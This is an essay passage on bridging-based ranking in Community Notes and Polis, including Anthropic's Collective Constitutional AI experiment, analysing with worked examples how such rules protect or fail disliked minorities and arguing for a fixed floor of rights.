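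## Community Notes and Polis: rewarding agreement across divided groups

Scattered intolerance protects minorities only by accident. A developer could build similar protection on purpose by adopting a proposal only if people who usually disagree support it. Researchers call this bridging. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, works this way, as does Polis, a public consultation website that Anthropic has used to write principles for an AI model. Bridging is good at stopping one side from banning a group that the other side tolerates. But it does little for a group both sides dislike, and it lets either side block measures that would protect a minority.

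### Approval from people who usually disagree

Social media companies mostly rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares, which can reward posts that make people angry. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, propose also rewarding whatever increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They want to make conflict more constructive, not to make everyone hold the same views.

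Trust is hard to measure, so most bridging systems instead measure approval from clusters of people who would normally disagree, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls "diverse approval". By this measure, a post with 40 likes from each party scores higher than one with 100 likes from Democrats alone. But two camps may both enjoy an insult to a third group, and the insult would then score well without increasing anyone's trust in that group.

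### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that decides which notes everyone sees. It predicts each rating as:

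predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the baseline, which reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for lenient raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, which reflects how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the viewpoint term. It is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

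The system calculates the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without any information about which side each person is on. People who rate the same notes alike therefore get similar values of *f*ᵤ. In practice, left-leaning raters get negative values and right-leaning raters get positive ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

Only the note term, *i*ₙ, counts towards publication. X shows a note to everyone if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds for the core model, though X has since added other models and checks.

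Often the note term and the viewpoint term could explain the same ratings equally well. The fitting procedure therefore adds a penalty for large values:

total to minimise = sum of squared errors + 0.15 × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy, so the model attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint. A note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people on both sides rate it helpful.

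The table shows this calculation for three invented notes with 20 ratings each. For simplicity, the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *f*ᵤ is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| Ratings | Found it helpful | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 left-leaning raters, all "helpful" | 100% | −0.50 | 0.10 | No |
| 18 left-leaning raters "helpful", 2 right-leaning raters "not helpful" | 90% | −0.50 | 0.10 | No |
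| 10 raters from each side, 9 of each "helpful" | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

For the note with 18 helpful ratings, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one. These predictions match every rating, so the note term has no approval left to explain. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have published all three notes.

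### Whether it works as a fact-checker

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Democrats rated the model's notes as helpful about 3 percentage points more often than the other notes, and Republicans about 10 points more often. In later experiments on Twitter itself, notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or share a post.

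Other researchers have also found large effects. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. (Miller and colleagues run Community Notes.)

The drawback of requiring agreement across divided groups is that most notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reported on an analysis of all 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025, which found that more than 90% were never published. Many of these probably should not have been, but the requirement also holds back accurate notes that only one side likes.

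If a false rumour about a minority circulates and one camp dislikes that minority, people in that camp may rate a correction as unhelpful. The correction then stays hidden, however accurate it is, while the rumour stays up. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study of 13 countries which found that Community Notes systematically under-moderated polarising content around recent elections.

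Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes, and TikTok has also copied the idea. But Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, points out that neither company shares data as openly as X. Outsiders can rerun X's model on the public ratings, but they can't do the same with Meta's version to check whose disagreement it takes into account.

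### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Through March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the think tank R Street. By May, eight AI accounts were writing just over half of all visible notes. Miller and colleagues report that in June a single AI system, the Community Writer, built by X's own team, wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Human ratings still decide which notes appear.

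Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among people with strong views, especially on the right. X published 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, possibly because AI writers had to wait until users had flagged a post, so their notes arrived later and got fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes got slightly higher scores (0.21 against 0.18). CJR, a journalism magazine, describes AI notes as neither obviously better nor obviously worse than human ones.

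The Community Writer is an early example of an AI system built to win approval from both sides. It learns from past ratings which posts are likely to get a successful note, drafts several versions, and deletes notes that are doing badly. X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes, with a limit of 50 a day at a net success rate of 10% and 500 at 20%. These incentives favour neutral, well-sourced notes. They probably also steer AI writers away from any subject on which the camps disagree, which could include false claims about a group that only one camp dislikes.

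### Polis and group-informed consensus

Community Notes places people on a continuous scale, whereas Polis sorts them into groups. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Taiwan's government used Polis in consultations on how to regulate Uber, among other subjects. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the analysis:

1. Polis records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
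2. It reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five clusters, called opinion groups, choosing the number that separates people most clearly.
4. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates together.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for each group's estimate:

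estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate 50% before anyone has voted. If 8 of a group's 10 voters agree, the estimate is 9/12, or 75%. Multiplying all the groups' estimates gives the group-informed consensus, a score from 0 to 1. A small group that unites against a statement can keep the score low even if everyone else agrees.

The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five. The same organisation says in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect the groups, so the designers' choice of clustering method affects which statements succeed.

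### Writing an AI's principles with Polis

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region, and all of them had already read about or discussed generative AI. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

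The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, unintelligible or hateful, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues then kept the statements with the highest group-informed consensus, with a cut-off of 0.723 that gave them 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was already using. Merging similar statements left 75 principles. They trained one model on these and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's constitution.

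The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. On a test for stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, which the public's principles mention specifically. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair. The larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one, because a product of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% of each group to agree. But the process recognised only two groups, and any other minority counted just as part of one of them.

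The principles that passed are fairly encouraging for disliked groups. Under them, the model should discourage "hatred or bigotry", treat everyone equally well, and encourage acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations. People in both groups supported equal treatment as a general rule, as did the Swiss voters who agreed that citizenship decisions should be free of discrimination.

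Political tolerance requires more than politeness, but support for more specific protections is less clear. The 21 statements that the organisers supplied to start the discussion included one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech even when the content was offensive. Neither is among the 75 principles. Anthropic's constitution names freedom of expression, assembly and religion, whereas the public's refers more vaguely to the human right to freedom.

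The experiment also doesn't show how hostile statements would fare under the bridging rule, because the organisers removed hateful ones before most people could vote on them. That was a sensible precaution for a company training a chatbot, but it means that moderators, rather than the bridging rule, protected disliked groups from the worst proposals.

Later projects have changed the method. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) set out to combine what the public wants with expert knowledge. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of its two ranking methods scored each statement by its level of agreement in the least supportive group, which keeps scores from falling as the number of groups rises. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, so the project's results are weak evidence of what a wider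 public would agree on.

### A ban that both camps want

Two camps of equal size, voting on four proposals, show what bridging can and can't prevent. The figures are invented.

| Proposal | Camp 1 agrees | Camp 2 agrees | All voters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a group that only camp 1 dislikes | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Protect that group from discrimination, against camp 1's wishes | 20% | 90% | 55% | 0.18 |
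| Ban a third group that both camps dislike | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Let that third group meet freely | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

In an ordinary vote, the ban that only camp 1 wants would pass if camp 1 were slightly larger. Bridging gives it a very low score whatever the camps' sizes. Bridging therefore improves on majority rule in a country with two hostile parties.

Bridging also blocks the bargain in the earlier example, where three factions passed a package of bans by 60 votes to 40. If the neutral citizens form their own opinion group, their agreement with the package is close to zero, and so is the product across groups. The same happens if five factions each want a different ban, because four of the five groups oppose each proposal. So when intolerance is scattered, bridging protects minorities at least as well as separate votes do.

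The score does not help the third group in this way. The ban on that group scores more than five times as high as either a ban that one camp wants or letting the group meet. A system that ranked proposals by this score would present the ban as common ground. Ranking proposals by their support in the least supportive group gives the same order, with 70% for the ban and 30% for letting the third group meet.

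Some groups are disliked on both sides of a deep divide, as the ultra-Orthodox are by Jewish and Arab Israelis and racist groups are by Democrats and Republicans. The surveys suggest which groups both sides might agree to ban, but they don't show that both sides would support a ban.

The US Senate's votes of 1924 are a more troubling example. If the two parties are treated as camps, the 76–2 vote against keeping the Gentlemen's Agreement with Japan gives a product of about 0.95 when the parties' shares of support are multiplied. Senators were much more evenly divided over which census to use for the European quotas. A bridging rule would have ranked excluding the Japanese above the choice of census because the Japanese had so few defenders in either party.

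A high threshold gives minorities some protection. The ban with a score of 0.49 would have fallen short of Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each of two camps if they agree equally. In the simplified version of Community Notes, a proposal would need about 80% agreement on each side. But such thresholds would not have stopped the Senate in 1924, and they also block most measures that would help a minority.

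The rule for what happens when no proposal passes is therefore crucial. Andy Masley gives an example in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*: a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim votes on whether to sell land for a mosque. Suppose all the Muslims and 30% of the Catholics are in favour. Leaving out everyone else, the product of the two groups' levels of support is 0.30 for selling the land and zero for refusing, so neither proposal has broad support. The Muslims then get their mosque if they may build unless the town forbids it, but not if they need the town's permission. Bridging therefore protects a minority's existing freedoms much better than it helps the minority gain new ones.

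An AI system that decides who may hire a hall must approve or refuse every request, so it needs a default. The developer has to choose that default, and when the camps disagree about a group, the choice may matter more than the bridging rule.

### Minorities too small to form a group

Polis's claim to respect minority dissent depends on the minority showing up as an opinion group. For example, 200 people take part in a consultation, and Polis finds two camps of 100. Five members of group A are in camp 1. A proposal to ban A's meetings wins 85 votes in camp 1 and 90 in camp 2. Using Polis's formula, the product is:

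86/102 × 91/102 = 0.75

That is above Anthropic's cut-off, even though all five members of A voted no. If Polis had put them in a group of their own, the product would have been:

86/97 × 91/102 × 1/7 = 0.11

The votes are identical in both cases. But Polis would probably not separate the five, because it groups people by their overall pattern of votes. If A's members vote like the rest of camp 1 on most other subjects, Polis will place them near it on the map. And since Polis allows at most five groups, a country with twenty small minorities can't have a group for each.

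Community Notes has a similar blind spot. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagreed along at least two dimensions. One was left against right. They interpret the other, which X's model doesn't track, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second dimension but 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were less helpful.

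A disagreement that the model doesn't capture can still block a note if it is large, because many people will rate the note as unhelpful. A tiny minority has too few raters to block a note this way. If 1% of raters belong to group A and all of them reject a note that insults A, they lower its average rating by at most one percentage point.

A more basic problem for small language communities is that they have too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the rule did not seem to treat Greek notes worse.

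People who keep disagreeing with the consensus may also lose their influence. In the 2022 version of Community Notes, the system ignored raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' final labels. Together with a check on people's record as note writers, this removed about half of all raters. The filter was meant to exclude careless or malicious people, but it can't easily distinguish them from a minority that is often outvoted. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper arguing that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority's view.

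An organiser could instead define the groups in advance and give A's members one of their own, much like adding the target to the list of groups in maximin training. But the organiser would have to know beforehand which groups were in danger. An intolerant faction could also ask for its own group, and five people who hated A could then block a proposal to protect A as easily as A's members could block a ban. To avoid this, the organiser could let a group veto only restrictions on its own members. A would then have something close to a right, and its safety would no longer depend on how many people in each camp support it.

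### A fixed floor of rights

The more direct solution is to put some rights out of reach of any vote, however broad the agreement. For example, developers might prohibit an AI system from denying a group an ordinary liberty, such as holding a meeting, on the grounds that other people dislike the group. They could still use bridging for everything else. These rights would protect the third group in the table, and small minorities that the clustering overlooks.

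In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue for a fixed floor on broader grounds. They think that human preferences often lead societies into trouble, even when people agree on them, and that developers therefore should not train AI to follow pooled preferences. Their floor is competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they would let AI systems adapt to people's differing values only above it.

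This floor would help disliked groups in some ways. An honest system could not spread rumours about A that it had reason to think false, and Kazeev and Phan's idea of lawfulness rules out selective enforcement, such as arresting only A's members for jaywalking. But the floor contains no list of minority rights. If a legislature lawfully banned A's meetings, an accurate, honest and law-abiding system might still help enforce the ban. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

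Somebody also has to write the floor, and at present the developers mostly do. Masley is content with this in some cases, and argues that today's AI models would become much more conservative if the public voted on their values. Masley also admits to sharing many of the models' current values. People who don't share them have less reason to trust the developers, and even people who do can't be sure that the company's next owner will agree. This is Madison's objection to a will independent of the majority, and it applies even when a developer has good intentions.

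A legislature could write the floor instead, and courts could enforce it. A company would then find the floor harder to change, and people could appeal to someone outside the company. But legislatures passed the 1924 Act and the repressive laws of the Red Scare, so the floor would need the kind of protection constitutions give basic rights.

The public could also help write it, since Americans in both opinion groups supported general principles of equal treatment, as Swiss voters had. People may be most willing to accept such limits on their own power while different people dislike different groups, since their own group could be the next target. Once most people fear the same group, they have less to gain from a rule that protects it.

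However, general rules leave hard cases open because principles can conflict, as they did for many tolerant people in the Norwegian experiment. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts. If a developer instead asked which answer both camps preferred, their shared hostility could affect how the floor is interpreted. A court or another independent body would have to decide these cases and, like the Swiss councils, give reasons that the people affected could challenge.

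The rules for changing the floor matter as much as its first version. Requiring both camps to agree to any amendment would stop one party from removing rights after winning an election, but it would not protect a group that both camps had turned against. Constitutions often address this by adding delay, such as requiring a second vote after an election. A delay of a year or two would have outlasted the brief rise in Israeli Jews' dislike of Arab citizens in 2022, but not the Red Scare, which lasted a decade.
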